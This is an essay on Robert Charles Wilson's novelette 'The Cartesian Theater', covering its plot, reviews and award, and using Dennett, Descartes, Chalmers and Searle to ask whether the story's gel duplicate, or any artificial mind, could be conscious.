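# Robert Charles Wilson's "The Cartesian Theater" and the question of artificial minds

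## The story and how it was received

"The Cartesian Theater" is a science fiction novelette by the Canadian writer Robert Charles Wilson. It came out in January 2006 and in 2007 won the Theodore Sturgeon Memorial Award, a juried annual prize for short science fiction. In the future Wilson imagines, machines do the work, and an artist makes duplicates of living creatures and lets them die before an audience. Both the artist and the law regard these duplicates as machines without souls. The title is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for the mistaken idea that there is a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer.

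Wilson, born in 1953, is best known for *Spin*, a novel in which something abruptly cuts the Earth off from the rest of the universe. It won the 2006 Hugo Award, which science fiction fans vote on. *Gary K. Wolfe reviews Robert Charles Wilson* (2013) calls him a master of such large, seemingly inexplicable events. Rich Horton's *Birthday Review* (2018) finds his novels quiet in tone and centred on character, despite their extravagant ideas. The novelette "The Cartesian Theater" first appeared in *Futureshocks*, an anthology of sixteen new stories about dangers the future may bring, edited by Lou Anders for Roc.

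### A future without work

James Gunn, a science fiction writer and Sturgeon juror, described the story's setting when he presented the award, in a speech that Truesdale (2007) printed in *2007 Campbell/Sturgeon Award Winners*. The story takes place in the twenty-second century, when artificial intelligences and robots (called "aibots") do the work. Everyone receives a basic income, the Dole, and nobody has to hold a job, though many people work anyway to afford a few more luxuries. The population has shrunk. People live longer, and some of the dead can still hold a conversation through neuroprostheses, devices that do the work of nervous tissue. The narrator's dead grandfather, a former trial lawyer, says that only entertainment and the law are left for humans to do.

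In a 2024 post on the blog Classics of Science Fiction, James Wallace Harris pictures people earning extra money in something like a world where everyone is a YouTuber. Anders (2007), in *The Cartesian Theater wins Sturgeon*, calls this future the "Rationalization" and emphasizes that idle people have a hard time filling their days and justifying their existence.

Other readers described a harsher setting. Speculiction's *Review of "The Cartesian Theater" by Robert Charles Wilson* (2014) described an economic collapse caused by robots replacing human labour, after which people can always get money but still struggle to live. Mahesh Raj Mohan, reviewing *Futureshocks* for the online speculative fiction magazine Strange Horizons, wrote instead that a population crash came first and led to the economy in which no one has to work. Gunn did not explain the sequence, but he mentioned Doletown,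 the underground ghetto where the artist lives. Its name suggests that the Dole, the basic income, keeps people alive without making them comfortable.

The aibots do not count as conscious in this society. Harris thinks they seem close to awareness, but he points out that if they ever became sentient, people could no longer keep them as slaves. The whole arrangement, Dole included, depends on a judgement about which things have minds.

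Wilson set another story, "YFL-500", in the same future. It opens Anders's 2007 anthology *Fast Forward 1* and, like the novelette, deals with how artists work, but the two stories share no characters. David Soyka, reviewing the anthology for Strange Horizons, described "YFL-500" as a parable about the use of copyright and the gullibility of men.

### The plot

Toby, the narrator, lives on the Dole and has a talent for finding other people on the Dole who would rather stay lost. An anonymous rich patron wants to pay, unconditionally, for a show by Jafar Bloom, an elusive artist. In Harris's account, the fullest in print, the patron hires Lada Joshi to find Bloom and make the offer, and Joshi hires Toby to do the finding. She then sends Toby to find Philo Novembre, a retired philosopher, and get him to attend the first showing of Bloom's work, which has the same title as the story.

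Speculiction's reviewer describes the job as gray work that Toby takes on for his ex-wife. The reviewer for Tangent Online, a magazine devoted to short science fiction and fantasy, says Toby suspects he should find out who is behind the commission and why. The client has no visible motive and the guest list includes a philosopher, so the first part of the story reads like a detective plot in which the client is the mystery.

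Bloom makes art out of death. He links a living creature to a facsimile, a duplicate in electrically sensitive gel. When he cuts the link, the facsimile dies within thirty seconds, in what Gunn called agony. Harris says the device proves something philosophical that science cannot prove, but declines to elaborate.

After the affair gets him into trouble, Toby visits his grandfather's grave to ask for advice. Neuroprostheses preserve enough of the dead man's memories for Toby to talk to him. Bloom is an artist and the grandfather was a lawyer, the only two occupations left to humans in this world.

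None of the reviewers names the patron, says what happens when Novembre sits down to watch, or gives away the last scene. Gunn told his audience about Bloom, the facsimile and the question of its soul, then said he would reveal no more. Speculiction's reviewer leaves the technicalities for readers to discover. Harris says the story has a surprise ending, which he did not guess.

### Publication and the Sturgeon Award

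Anthologists soon reprinted the novelette. Jonathan Strahan put it in the first volume of *The Best Science Fiction and Fantasy of the Year* (2007), and Horton chose it for *Science Fiction: The Best of the Year, 2007 Edition*. Robert J. Sawyer included it in *Distant Early Warnings* (2009), a collection of Canadian science fiction. The story's entry in the online database Worlds Without End lists all three reprints. Neil Clarke included it in the June 2017 issue of his reprint magazine *Forever*, according to the bookseller Angus & Robertson.

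Gilles Goullet's French translation, "le Théâtre cartésien", appeared early in 2008 in *Mysterium*, a Wilson omnibus from the Paris publisher Denoël. The story fills some forty pages of the book, which contains two novels and six stories new to French. Quarante-Deux's *le Théâtre cartésien*, an entry in a French catalogue of science fiction, records that the translation was a finalist in the foreign short fiction category of the 2009 Grand Prix de l'Imaginaire, a French award for fantastic literature. There is no equivalent omnibus in English. In 2024, Harris could point readers to a scan of Horton's anthology in an online library, an electronic edition of Strahan's, and used copies of the others. He looked for an audiobook and found none.

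Reviewers, editors and other serious readers nominate stories for the Sturgeon Award during the winter, and an administrator ranks the nominations to make a list of finalists. A jury then reads every finalist and debates them in the spring. The 2007 jurors were Gunn, three other writers (Kij Johnson, Frederik Pohl and George Zebrowski) and Noel Sturgeon, the daughter of the award's namesake. They placed "The Cartesian Theater" first, Robert Reed's "A Billion Eves" second and Michael Swanwick's "Lord Weary's Empire" third, as SFScope's *Campbell, Sturgeon, and SFRA Award Winners Announced* (2007) reported. The Science Fiction Awards Database page *Robert Charles Wilson* shows that his "Julian: A Christmas Story" was on the same shortlist. The ceremony took place on 6 July 2007 in Kansas City, Missouri. The organisers had moved it from its usual location at the University of Kansas to coincide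 with a centennial celebration of Robert A. Heinlein.

The story was less popular with the wider public. Readers of the trade magazine *Locus* voted it seventeenth among the year's novelettes, according to SFADB's *Robert Charles Wilson Titles*, and Harris remarks that it was not a finalist for either the Hugo or the Nebula, the field's two best-known awards. These results don't conflict much with the jury's, because the five jurors had all read the same short list, while thousands of voters had each read whatever came their way.

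In his acceptance speech, Wilson said he was especially pleased to win for what he thinks of as "core" science fiction. By this he meant the tradition that runs from H. G. Wells through writers such as Heinlein and Sturgeon to the present, as distinct from "hard" science fiction, which emphasizes technical accuracy. He had aimed at the heart of that tradition in both of his shortlisted stories.

In a short interview, Truesdale pressed Wilson on the term "core science fiction". Wilson defined it as fiction written from inside the genre's history, or at least in informed response to it. He said that the genre since Wells has been unique in bringing "the sensibility of literary realism to the subject matter of fantasy". He acknowledged that this restrains the writer, and compared it to the syllable count of a haiku, without which there would be no haiku. He had nothing against fantasy or the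 genre's experimental fringes, and said he did not believe in literary manifestos that extend beyond the writer's own work. But he thought this tradition was valuable and perhaps a little fragile.

"The Cartesian Theater" is a fair example of what he was describing. Its fantastic element is a machine that produces a double of a living thing. Wilson surrounds it with a hired man on an awkward errand, an ex-wife, and a grandfather whom the man visits at the cemetery for advice.

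### What reviewers made of it

Mohan gave the story its warmest early review, writing in Strange Horizons that it "may be the strongest entry in the anthology". He cited it as an example of what makes *Futureshocks* work, saying that Wilson develops a central idea into a gripping and unsettling tale that leaves the reader with more to think about. Mohan had gone through all sixteen stories and disliked several, so his praise carries more weight than the congratulations of Anders, who had bought the story, or of Gunn, who had voted for it.

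The reviewer for Tangent Online finds the opening "a bit pokey" and Wilson's prose nothing to rave about, but ranks the science fiction in the story with the best in recent memory for the way it joins new work in neuroscience to very old philosophical questions. The reviewer also admits to arriving late at a family lunch because of the story. Mohan agrees about the idea, but calls the story extremely well done and has no complaint about its prose or pace.

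Jérôme-Olivier Allard gave a third opinion of the prose when he reviewed the French omnibus in *Le volet en ligne* (2008), from the Quebec magazine Solaris. He praised Wilson's style as airy and elegant, but he was judging the whole volume and preferred the title novel to the shorter pieces. He was also reading Goullet's French translation, so at least some of the elegance must be Goullet's.

Several critics emphasized how dark the story is. The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Futureshocks* described it as a test of the "human" soul in which artificial constructions die in agony for an audience's amusement, and concluded from the anthology as a whole that people are the most frightening thing about the future. Colin Harvey, reviewing Strahan's anthology for Strange Horizons, called the story grim. The anthology also included stories about artificial intelligence and digital lives by Cory Doctorow,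 Walter Jon Williams and Ian McDonald. Harvey thought each was worth mentioning, but objected that together they made the science fiction half of the book feel narrow.

Speculiction's reviewer wrote about the story eight years after it appeared and placed it in a line of fiction about copied minds, with Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* and David Marusek's "The Wedding Album". The review is the most mixed of the group. It calls the premise simple, its treatment obvious and the philosophy perhaps "a touch overt", but finds the presentation forceful. The reviewer believes that the doubling at the story's centre would move even a hardened reader. Tangent Online's critic came to a similar overall view, but found the ideas exciting and the style plain.

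The reviewer at Speculiction also wished that Wilson had left out the last paragraph, calling it "muddling/meddling", but Harris got "a big kick" out of the story and singled out the surprise at the end as one of its pleasures. A reader could agree with both if the surprise comes before the last paragraph, but neither critic says whether it does.

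## What a Cartesian theater is

"Cartesian" refers to René Descartes (1596–1650), a French philosopher who held that a person consists of two substances: a body, which takes up space and works mechanically, like a clock, and a mind, which takes up no space and whose whole nature is to think. He had to explain how the two affect each other, since a pin in the foot hurts and a decision to walk moves the legs.

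Descartes thought the mind and body meet at the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain. Most parts of the brain come in left and right pairs, but there is only one pineal gland, and it sits on the midline. We have two eyes but see one world, so Descartes reasoned that the two images must merge somewhere before they reach the mind, and the gland seemed the likely place. Nobody defends this now. The gland secretes melatonin, a hormone that helps regulate sleep, and Descartes never explained to his critics' satisfaction how a mind without size or weight could push on it.

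Descartes himself warned against picturing the mind at the gland as a small person watching a screen. In his *Optics* (1637) he explains how to cut away the back of an ox's eye, cover the hole with paper or eggshell, and see a picture of the scene in front of the eye. He thought a similar picture passes into the brain, but he told readers not to suppose that we see by looking at it, as if we had further eyes inside the brain. In his view, the motions that make up the picture act directly on the soul and cause it to have sensations.

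Ignoring this warning leads to an infinite regress. Suppose that seeing a tree means that an image of the tree appears in the brain and a homunculus, a little person inside the head, looks at it. The homunculus then has to see the image, which requires another image and a smaller homunculus inside its own head, and so on, so seeing is never explained. Descartes could stop the regress by appealing to a soul that needs no eyes, though this left the mystery of how the soul and the pineal gland interact. Someone who thinks the mind is entirely physical can't appeal to such a soul.

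### Dennett's target

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) coined the phrase "Cartesian theater" in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). He used it to criticize fellow materialists who had given up the soul but still assumed there was a central place in the brain where consciousness happens. He called their view Cartesian materialism, though Descartes himself was not a materialist.

In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett had argued that a theorist may divide a mind into homunculi, or little agents, as long as each is much stupider than the whole, because the division can then end in parts so simple that a machine could do their jobs. He objected to a homunculus that has all the abilities it was supposed to explain.

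Dennett made the more technical case with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne in "Time and the Observer" (1992). They admit that hardly anyone openly defends Cartesian materialism, but say it survives as a habit of thought. This makes the charge hard to test against any particular theorist, so much depends on the examples they offer as evidence of the habit. They returned to the charge in "Escape from the Cartesian Theater" (1992), their reply to the paper's commentators, and were pleased to find that some commentators had already published similar ideas.

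Dennett and Kinsbourne start their argument with fireworks. The flash reaches a distant spectator before the bang because light travels faster than sound. We can say when each arrived if we treat the spectator as a single point, but this doesn't work inside the head. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel found that people take 30 to 40 milliseconds longer to press a button for a light than for a sound. Sound travels about ten metres in that time, so he calculated that a flash and a bang ten metres away become available to the brain together. But Pöppel had timed button presses. To time the *experience*, he would have needed a place in the brain where a signal's arrival counts as the experience, and signal A may reach one region before signal B while B reaches another before A. Dennett and Kinsbourne see no reason why the order in either region should determine which came first for the person.

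Signals also don't have to arrive in the order in which events seem to happen. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a British commander in Calcutta in 1815 who hears about the Battle of New Orleans before he hears about the peace treaty signed fifteen days before the battle. His letters are dated, so he can work out that the treaty came first without having them delivered again in the right order. Signals in the brain aren't dated like letters, but processes there can likewise settle what came first by comparing the signals' contents, whatever order they arrived in.

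### Two spots and a change of colour

Dennett's best-known example is an experiment that the psychologists Paul Kolers and Michael von Grünau published in 1976. Psychologists had long known that two spots a little way apart, lit in quick succession, look like one moving spot. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours. The illusion might disappear, or the moving spot might change gradually from one colour to the other.

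According to *The Logic of Appearance*, an essay on Dennett and phenomenology, each spot lit up for about 150 milliseconds, with a gap of about 50 between them, so the green spot came on 200 milliseconds after the red one. Viewers reported a single moving spot that started out red and abruptly turned green about halfway across. Kolers gave them a pointer, and they used it to mark where the colour had changed.

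The brain cannot register green before light from the green spot reaches the eye, and on a first trial viewers cannot guess the second spot's colour or position. So whatever produces the mid-course colour change must happen after the green spot appears, although the change seems to viewers to happen before the spot reaches its destination.

The effect, known as colour phi, is less uniform than this suggests. Shimojo (2014), in *Postdiction*, says only that observers "tended" to see an abrupt change. The vision scientist Michael Bach writes that he is "quite uncertain" what he sees in his online demonstration, *Colour Phi Phenomenon*. This variation doesn't undermine Dennett's argument, which needs only some viewers to see the change.

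Dennett named the two obvious explanations after two ways of falsifying history. On the Orwellian account, the viewer is first conscious of a still red spot and then of a still green one. A fraction of a second later, a false memory of movement and changing colour replaces both experiences. On the Stalinesque account, named after the show trials, nothing reaches consciousness until the brain has registered both spots and added the movement between them. The viewer then accurately remembers an experience that was false from the start.

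In one possible test, people press a button as soon as they are conscious of red. Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that showing a green spot 200 milliseconds after the red one would make little or no difference to how fast people press, and they argue that ordinary reaction times are too short to include a hidden delay of that length. This seems to favour the Orwellian account, because people apparently respond to red before green can have affected them. But a Stalinesque theorist can answer that an unconscious process started the finger moving and that awareness of red came later.

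A similar exchange had already taken place in print. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet estimated that it takes up to half a second of brain activity for a person to become conscious of a touch on the skin. The philosopher Patricia Churchland asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they felt such a touch. They took 358 milliseconds on average. After allowing for the time needed to speak, she concluded that they must have been conscious of the touch within about 200 milliseconds. Libet replied that a person can begin to say "go" unconsciously.

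Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that no evidence could decide between the two accounts. Both sides can agree about when each piece of information arises in the brain, what it causes, what the viewer says, and how the experience feels in retrospect. They disagree only about whether the revision comes before or after the point at which information becomes conscious, and Dennett and Kinsbourne think there is no such point.

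Later experiments do not obviously avoid this argument. In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) defend what is in effect the Stalinesque account, in which the brain analyses a scene unconsciously for up to 400 milliseconds and then all its features become conscious at once. Their main evidence comes from two pairs of slightly offset bars, shown one after the other in 60 milliseconds, which people see as a single pair. A magnetic pulse to the back of the head can change which offset dominates in people's reports, even 400 milliseconds after the bars appear. They infer that conscious perception had not yet happened. But an Orwellian could say that the pulse changed the record of an earlier conscious experience. Herzog and his colleagues grant that experiments cannot determine what, if anything, a person perceives while the features are still being combined.

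### Multiple drafts

Dennett's alternative, the multiple drafts model, has no line in the brain that information must cross to become conscious. Different processes in the brain pick out shape, colour, position and movement at different times and places. Once a process has detected a feature, no inner viewer has to detect it again. The results feed into one another and into speech, action and memory, and later results can overwrite earlier ones. Dennett compares this to a text that circulates by email while its author keeps revising it. People read and act on early versions, so calling any one version the published text becomes arbitrary.

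What a person reports therefore depends partly on when someone asks. In colour phi, the brain registers the two colours and positions and soon afterwards arrives at the result that one spot moved and changed colour. If this happens quickly enough, the result displaces any competing version before the person can report it. With a somewhat longer interval between the spots, people do report a still red spot, then a green one, and then a sense that the first must have moved. The model also does away with the intervening pictures. Once the brain has registered that something moved, it doesn't need to depict a spot in positions where there was none, just as the commander in Calcutta didn't need to stage a pageant of the treaty and the battle.

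Dennett warned that the model is "initially deeply counterintuitive", and many philosophers have resisted the step from "nobody could tell" to "there is no fact". Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on the morning of his death, even though nobody will ever find out what it was. There could likewise be a definite moment when the viewer became conscious of red, even if no test could reveal it.

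Dennett replied that a person can have a certain number of hairs without it seeming so to anyone, but that experience is different. A conscious experience that left no mark on what the person believed, said or remembered would be a way things seemed to someone without seeming that way to them, which made no sense to him. The reply is persuasive for fractions of a second but much less so for longer periods. A patient who feels pain during an operation and then forgets it because of a drug has still been in pain. Dennett and Kinsbourne can accept this, because they agree that we can tell experience from later memory over longer periods. If someone tampered with your brain on Monday so that you remembered a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, you still would not have seen her there.

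Keuninckx and Cleeremans (2021), in *The color phi phenomenon*, raise a different objection. They argue that if perception is physical, some brain activity must at some point correspond to what the person sees, however odd it is. They built small networks of simulated neurons to show how such activity could arise. In a circuit of four neurons, the response to the second of two signals could come before the response to the first. A larger network produced colour phi without being trained to. They suggest that the illusion may have nothing to do with consciousness as such.

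This weakens colour phi as a special clue to consciousness more than it weakens the multiple drafts model. Dennett and Kinsbourne accept that the brain registers movement somewhere, but they deny that it must then display the movement to an observer, or that one moment of activity marks the start of the experience. In the four-neuron circuit, Keuninckx and Cleeremans had to choose the level of activity that would count as perception. They set it at half the maximum and called the choice arbitrary.

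A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 bears less directly on the same question. The Cogitate Consortium tested two leading theories of consciousness against each other by recording the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a burst of activity makes it available across the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a highly interconnected physical structure, which its supporters place mainly towards the back of the cortex. The researchers mostly failed to find the burst that workspace theorists expected when an image disappeared, or the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that the rival theory required. They found information about the images in several regions. The experiment gave no clear support to the idea that consciousness happens at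 a single place or moment, though neither theory includes a little viewer and the experiment did not test Dennett's claim about split-second revisions.

### Whose theater is it?

In the award speech that Truesdale printed, Gunn traced the story's title to a speculation by Descartes that the self is "a kind of internal gnome" connected to the world through the senses, and said that Bloom tries to externalize this Cartesian self. Gunn was wrong to attribute the gnome to Descartes, who had himself warned against it. It belongs to the picture that Dennett was mocking.

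Speculiction's reviewer also credits Descartes, and reads the story as one in which the homunculus turns up in the real world. The review treats the little man within, the soul and inner consciousness as different names for one thing. Dennett distinguishes them, holding that consciousness is real and that the little man and the immaterial soul are bad explanations of it. Wilson did not mention either philosopher in his acceptance speech or in the interview that followed. The phrase "Cartesian theater" had been in use for about fourteen years when *Futureshocks* came out, so he could have picked it up without reading Dennett, but his choice of a retired philosopher as the guest at Bloom's show suggests that he knew it came from a philosophical argument.

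Harris, writing on Classics of Science Fiction, says that the whole story is a Cartesian theater but doesn't explain why. One interpretation centers on Toby's dead grandfather, who hears about events only after they are over. This puts him in roughly the same position as the imagined observer in the brain, who learns of everything through reports.

Bloom's device fits Dennett's criticism more closely than Gunn's account of the title suggests. Gunn also told his audience that neither creature can be sure which of them is the duplicate until one dissolves. If so, the gel facsimile is no simpler than the animal it copies. Anyone who used the facsimile to explain how the animal sees would then have to explain how the facsimile sees, which would require another body and so begin a regress.

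Wilson also reverses Dennett's criticism. Dennett brought up the inner watcher in order to get rid of it, but Wilson gives it a body, and an audience can watch it die. He reverses Descartes too, who thought the soul could outlive the body, because in Bloom's show the supposed inner self is the part that dies. For both the artist and the law, the question is still in Descartes's terms, namely whether the facsimile has a soul, though Dennett would not have looked for one in the animal either.

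Wilson's premise has almost no bearing on Dennett's argument about timing. Dennett's doubts about whether an experience happened, or only a memory of one, apply to intervals like the 200 milliseconds between the spots. The facsimile takes up to thirty seconds to die, so nobody could use those doubts to dismiss its agony.

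## Whether the duplicate has a mind

Bloom copies a living creature into gel through neuroprosthetic arrays, then cuts the link and lets the copy die. Gunn, summarizing the procedure in the speech that Truesdale printed, leaves open what the gel does while the link is up. The creature's brain might control all the gel's movements, as a puppeteer controls a puppet. Or the gel might copy the brain's workings and run them itself, while the link keeps the two in step. Much of the argument about the copy's mind depends on which is right.

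### The defence, and Descartes on animals

Bloom and the law share a defence, which Gunn put in one sentence: the facsimile is a machine and can have no soul. That alone doesn't permit a show that Horton called "disgusting but legal". It needs one more premise, about who can suffer a wrong, and the full argument then goes like this:

1. A person can wrong only something that has a soul.
2. No machine has a soul.
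3. The facsimile is a machine.
4. So Bloom does not wrong the facsimile by killing it.

The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise.

Descartes argued in much the same way about animals. If someone built a machine with the organs and outward shape of a monkey, he wrote in the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), we could not tell it from a real one. He concluded that a monkey needs no soul to do what it does. He thought we could tell a machine in human shape from a person, because it could not reply sensibly to whatever people said to it and would fail at tasks that its parts did not suit. A cry of pain would prove nothing, since he thought a builder could easily make a machine that cried out that you were hurting it when you touched a certain spot.

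Descartes was more cautious about animal minds than his reputation suggests. In a 1649 letter, he told the English philosopher Henry More that nobody can prove that animals have no thoughts, since the human mind does not reach into their hearts. He also accepted that they have sensation, as far as it depends on a bodily organ, though scholars still disagree about whether he meant that they feel pain. But he said his view was kind to people because it cleared them of any suspicion of crime when they killed and ate animals.

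This is awkward for Bloom. If the creature at the other end of the link is an animal, Descartes would call it a soulless machine too, so calling the copy a machine no longer distinguishes it from the original. If the creature is human, Descartes's test is whether the copy can hold a conversation, and a good enough copy could. Few people would accept that test today, since chatbots converse fluently. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) reports broad agreement among scientists that current AI systems are not conscious, but much less agreement about why.

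The first premise is weaker still. Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. Bloom could answer that only a soul can suffer, but then the law rests on a theory about the cause of pain, and no court can inspect the gel, or the animal, for a soul.

The case that the facsimile has a mind starts from its similarity to the original. It behaves as the original would in pain, and if the gel copies the creature's brain, the same internal processes cause that behaviour. We have little more evidence than this when we decide that a dog is in pain. Behaviour alone is poor evidence, as Descartes's crying machine shows, so the argument depends on the claim that the gel copies the brain.

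### Which one is the copy

Gunn's remark that neither creature can be sure which is the duplicate seems to imply that the duplicate has a mind, since being unsure requires a point of view. But the remark proves much less if Bloom uses an animal that cannot wonder about such things. A mouse cannot be sure that it is not a copy, but the same is true of any object without a mind.

Suppose both creatures can ask the question. Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, discussed a similar case in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004). Dr. Evil, safe in a fortress on the moon, learns from a credible message that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him on Earth, that the duplicate is reading the same message in a replica of the fortress, and that they will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders. Elga argued that Dr. Evil should think it just as likely that he is the duplicate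 as that he is not, since everything he can see, remember or feel is the same in both cases, and that he therefore has a good reason to surrender. By the same reasoning, each of Bloom's creatures should give itself an even chance of being the one that is about to die. Some philosophers reply that this kind of ignorance doesn't justify any exact figure, but they don't claim that the creature can assume it is safe.

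A creature that trusted the law could try to escape the reasoning by arguing that it knows it is conscious, that under the law no facsimile is conscious, and that it must therefore be the original. But a facsimile that copied the creature's brain would go through the same steps and reach the same reassuring conclusion just before it dissolved. The facsimile would be mistaken about its safety, unless the law is right and nobody is there to be mistaken.

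Someone only partly confident in the law can calculate the risk of being Bloom's subject. Let *p* be the probability that the facsimile is conscious. If it is, you have an even chance of being it, and otherwise none, so your chance of being the one that dies is *p*/2. A lawyer who is 90 per cent sure that facsimiles feel nothing should therefore expect a 5 per cent chance of dying in agony within the minute. Anyone who would refuse those odds has some doubt about the second premise, at least as it applies to facsimiles.

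### Before and after the cut

Dennett (1978) wrote *Where Am I?*, a story about a mind, a duplicate and a broken link, almost thirty years before Wilson's. He tells it as a comic episode from his own life. Surgeons in Houston remove his brain, keep it alive in a vat, and connect it to his body by radio. He names the brain Yorick and the body Hamlet. Standing in front of the vat, he tries to think of himself as floating in it but can't.

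He then goes to recover a radioactive warhead from a tunnel under Tulsa, where the radio links fail one by one. He loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and finally his sight. When the last link breaks, he goes from being buried alive in Oklahoma to being disembodied in Houston. His body, Hamlet, is as dead as a heart donor's, except that its heart and lungs still work.

Hamlet was effectively a puppet, and it stopped acting when the link failed. Bloom's facsimile stays active for up to half a minute after he cuts the link, doing something that Gunn described as agony. This suggests that the gel had been doing at least some of a brain's work itself.

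The inference isn't safe, because bodies can do a lot without a brain. In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger put acid on the skin of a headless frog, and the frog wiped it off with the nearest foot. After Pflüger removed that foot, the frog eventually used the other one. He took this as a sign of consciousness in the spinal cord, but critics such as the philosopher Hermann Lotze thought it was purely mechanical. A defender of Bloom could likewise say that the facsimile's last half minute is a leftover reflex.

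A later part of Dennett's story offers a closer parallel. Dennett gets a new body, Fortinbras, and learns that technicians had built a computer copy of his brain, called Hubert, before he left for Tulsa. They sent Hubert the same signals as Yorick, and for weeks the two produced identical outputs at the same moments. In the *Clinton St. Quarterly* reprint (1985), Dennett calls this greatly encouraging but admits that it did not prove they had copied the brain's functional structure. Similarly, even an exact resemblance between Bloom's facsimile and the original would not show what was happening in the gel.

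Dennett can flip a switch that transfers control of his body from one brain to the other, and he notices no difference. At the end of the story he flips it in front of an audience, and the speaker who takes over is overjoyed. The two brains had drifted slightly out of step a couple of weeks earlier, and the gap had grown. Since then, the one without control had been trapped in the body, hearing its own voice say things it did not mean to say and unable to let the other know it existed.

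Dennett's fictional case helps with the question of how many minds Bloom has before he cuts the link, though it can't show whether a computer copy would be conscious. As long as Yorick and Hubert produce the same output, nothing the body says or does could reveal a second mind. One view is that two brains in exactly the same state share a single experience. On that view, the link leaves one mind with two bodies, and the cut creates a second mind, because from then on one of them is dying and the other isn't.

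Nick Bostrom defended the opposite view in *Quantity of Experience* (2006), arguing that two brains in the same state have two experiences that are alike. Otherwise, he pointed out, hurting someone could not add to the amount of suffering in a universe large enough to contain a duplicate of every brain. If he is right, the second subject already existed before Bloom cut anything.

If the facsimile has a working copy of the creature's brain, and that copy can support experience, then there is someone in the gel during those thirty seconds, whether the cut created that someone or only left them alone. Bloom is blameless only if the gel was a puppet with no working brain of its own, or if a copied brain made of gel cannot feel anything.

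### The same organization in gel

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that what the duplicate is made of would not matter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) summarizes his principle of organizational invariance as the claim that systems with the same functional organization have the same conscious experience. Functional organization, as Chalmers defined it, is the pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts, described in enough detail to determine everything the system can do.

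Chalmers argued for it in 1995 by imagining a surgeon who replaces a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did, so the person talks and acts as before. If the finished silicon brain has no experience, then experience either disappeared when a single neuron was replaced or faded along the way. The first is hard to believe. If experience faded, then at some point the person saw a faint pink and sincerely insisted that it was bright red, although nothing was wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers found this too implausible to accept.

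Chalmers also imagined installing a silicon circuit as a backup for part of a brain, with a switch between them much like the one in Dennett's story. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch could change the person's experience of red to blue and back. The person would never notice, because the rest of the brain would receive the same signals and they would think and say the same things. Chalmers did not consider either argument a strict proof. He thought that a copy without experience was logically possible but that the laws of nature very probably rule it out.

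The American philosopher John Searle gave the classic reply to claims of this kind in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He argued that a computer simulation of a process is not the process itself, so a simulated brain need not think or feel, just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) he gave the story of the silicon chips a different ending, in which the patient is going blind and wants to say so, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answered that the patient's horrified thoughts would need a cause, and nothing in the organization of the brain had changed to produce them.

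Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument, since Searle's patient has new thoughts that no physical change accounts for. Searle's point about simulation survives, but it helps Bloom less than it seems to. Searle denied that running the right program is enough for a mind, but he did not object to artificial minds as such. He called the brain itself a machine and said that a machine which duplicated its causal powers could think. His objection applies to Hubert because Hubert is a program. The facsimile is a physical thing with its own electrical activity, so Searle would have to ask whether the gel does what neurons do, and it would not matter that Bloom made it.

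Researchers who side with biology have also left open the possibility that something artificial could be conscious. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) traces the neuroscientist Anil Seth's doubts about conscious AI back to Searle. It also describes a related view that today's digital systems cannot be conscious, but that artificial systems that change continuously, as brains do, might be. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) likewise holds that the absence of living tissue does not settle whether a system is conscious, and that analogue materials need to be judged on their own terms.

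Integrated information theory supports the same conclusion. Ordinary computers lack the physical structure that the theory requires for consciousness, as *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) explains, but a gel might have it.

Nobody is close to settling the general dispute. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes consciousness studies as a "confusing cacophony" in which proponents of different theories partly talk past one another. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) classifies the objections to digital consciousness, and its authors say they disagree about how good those objections are.

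In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters, for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, are possible in principle. Respondents thought brain simulations were the kind most likely to be capable of it, and of the kinds in the survey, a simulated brain is the closest to Bloom's facsimile. Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. The 90 per cent is also the wrong figure to use for *p* in the calculation above, because a person can be nearly certain that some artificial mind is possible and still doubt that this particular gel contains one.

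### The grandfather and the aibots

If being a machine is enough to put the facsimile outside the law's protection, the same should hold for the story's other artificial minds. Gunn used the phrase "neuroprosthetic arrays" both for the devices that extend life past death and for those Bloom uses to make his duplicates. Speculiction's reviewer found the dead grandfather insightful about the story Toby brings him. If a mind that depends on such devices can't be real, Toby is asking advice from something that understands nothing.

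A lawyer could accept that. People consult books without thinking they are conscious. A better test is whether switching the grandfather off would wrong him or only deprive Toby of him. The law could treat him as dead, with no more rights than the facsimile. That would be consistent, though people with relatives in the cemetery would dislike it.

The lawyer might instead say that the grandfather once had a soul and the devices only keep it there longer. The difference between him and the facsimile would then be their history. He was a particular man who lived and died before he came to depend on machinery, while the facsimile began as a copy. History may well matter to whether he is still Toby's grandfather, but it is much harder to see why it should matter to whether either of them feels pain. History plays no part in Chalmers's argument, since a silicon brain that a surgeon produced by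 replacing one neuron at a time could have the same organization as one made in a factory.

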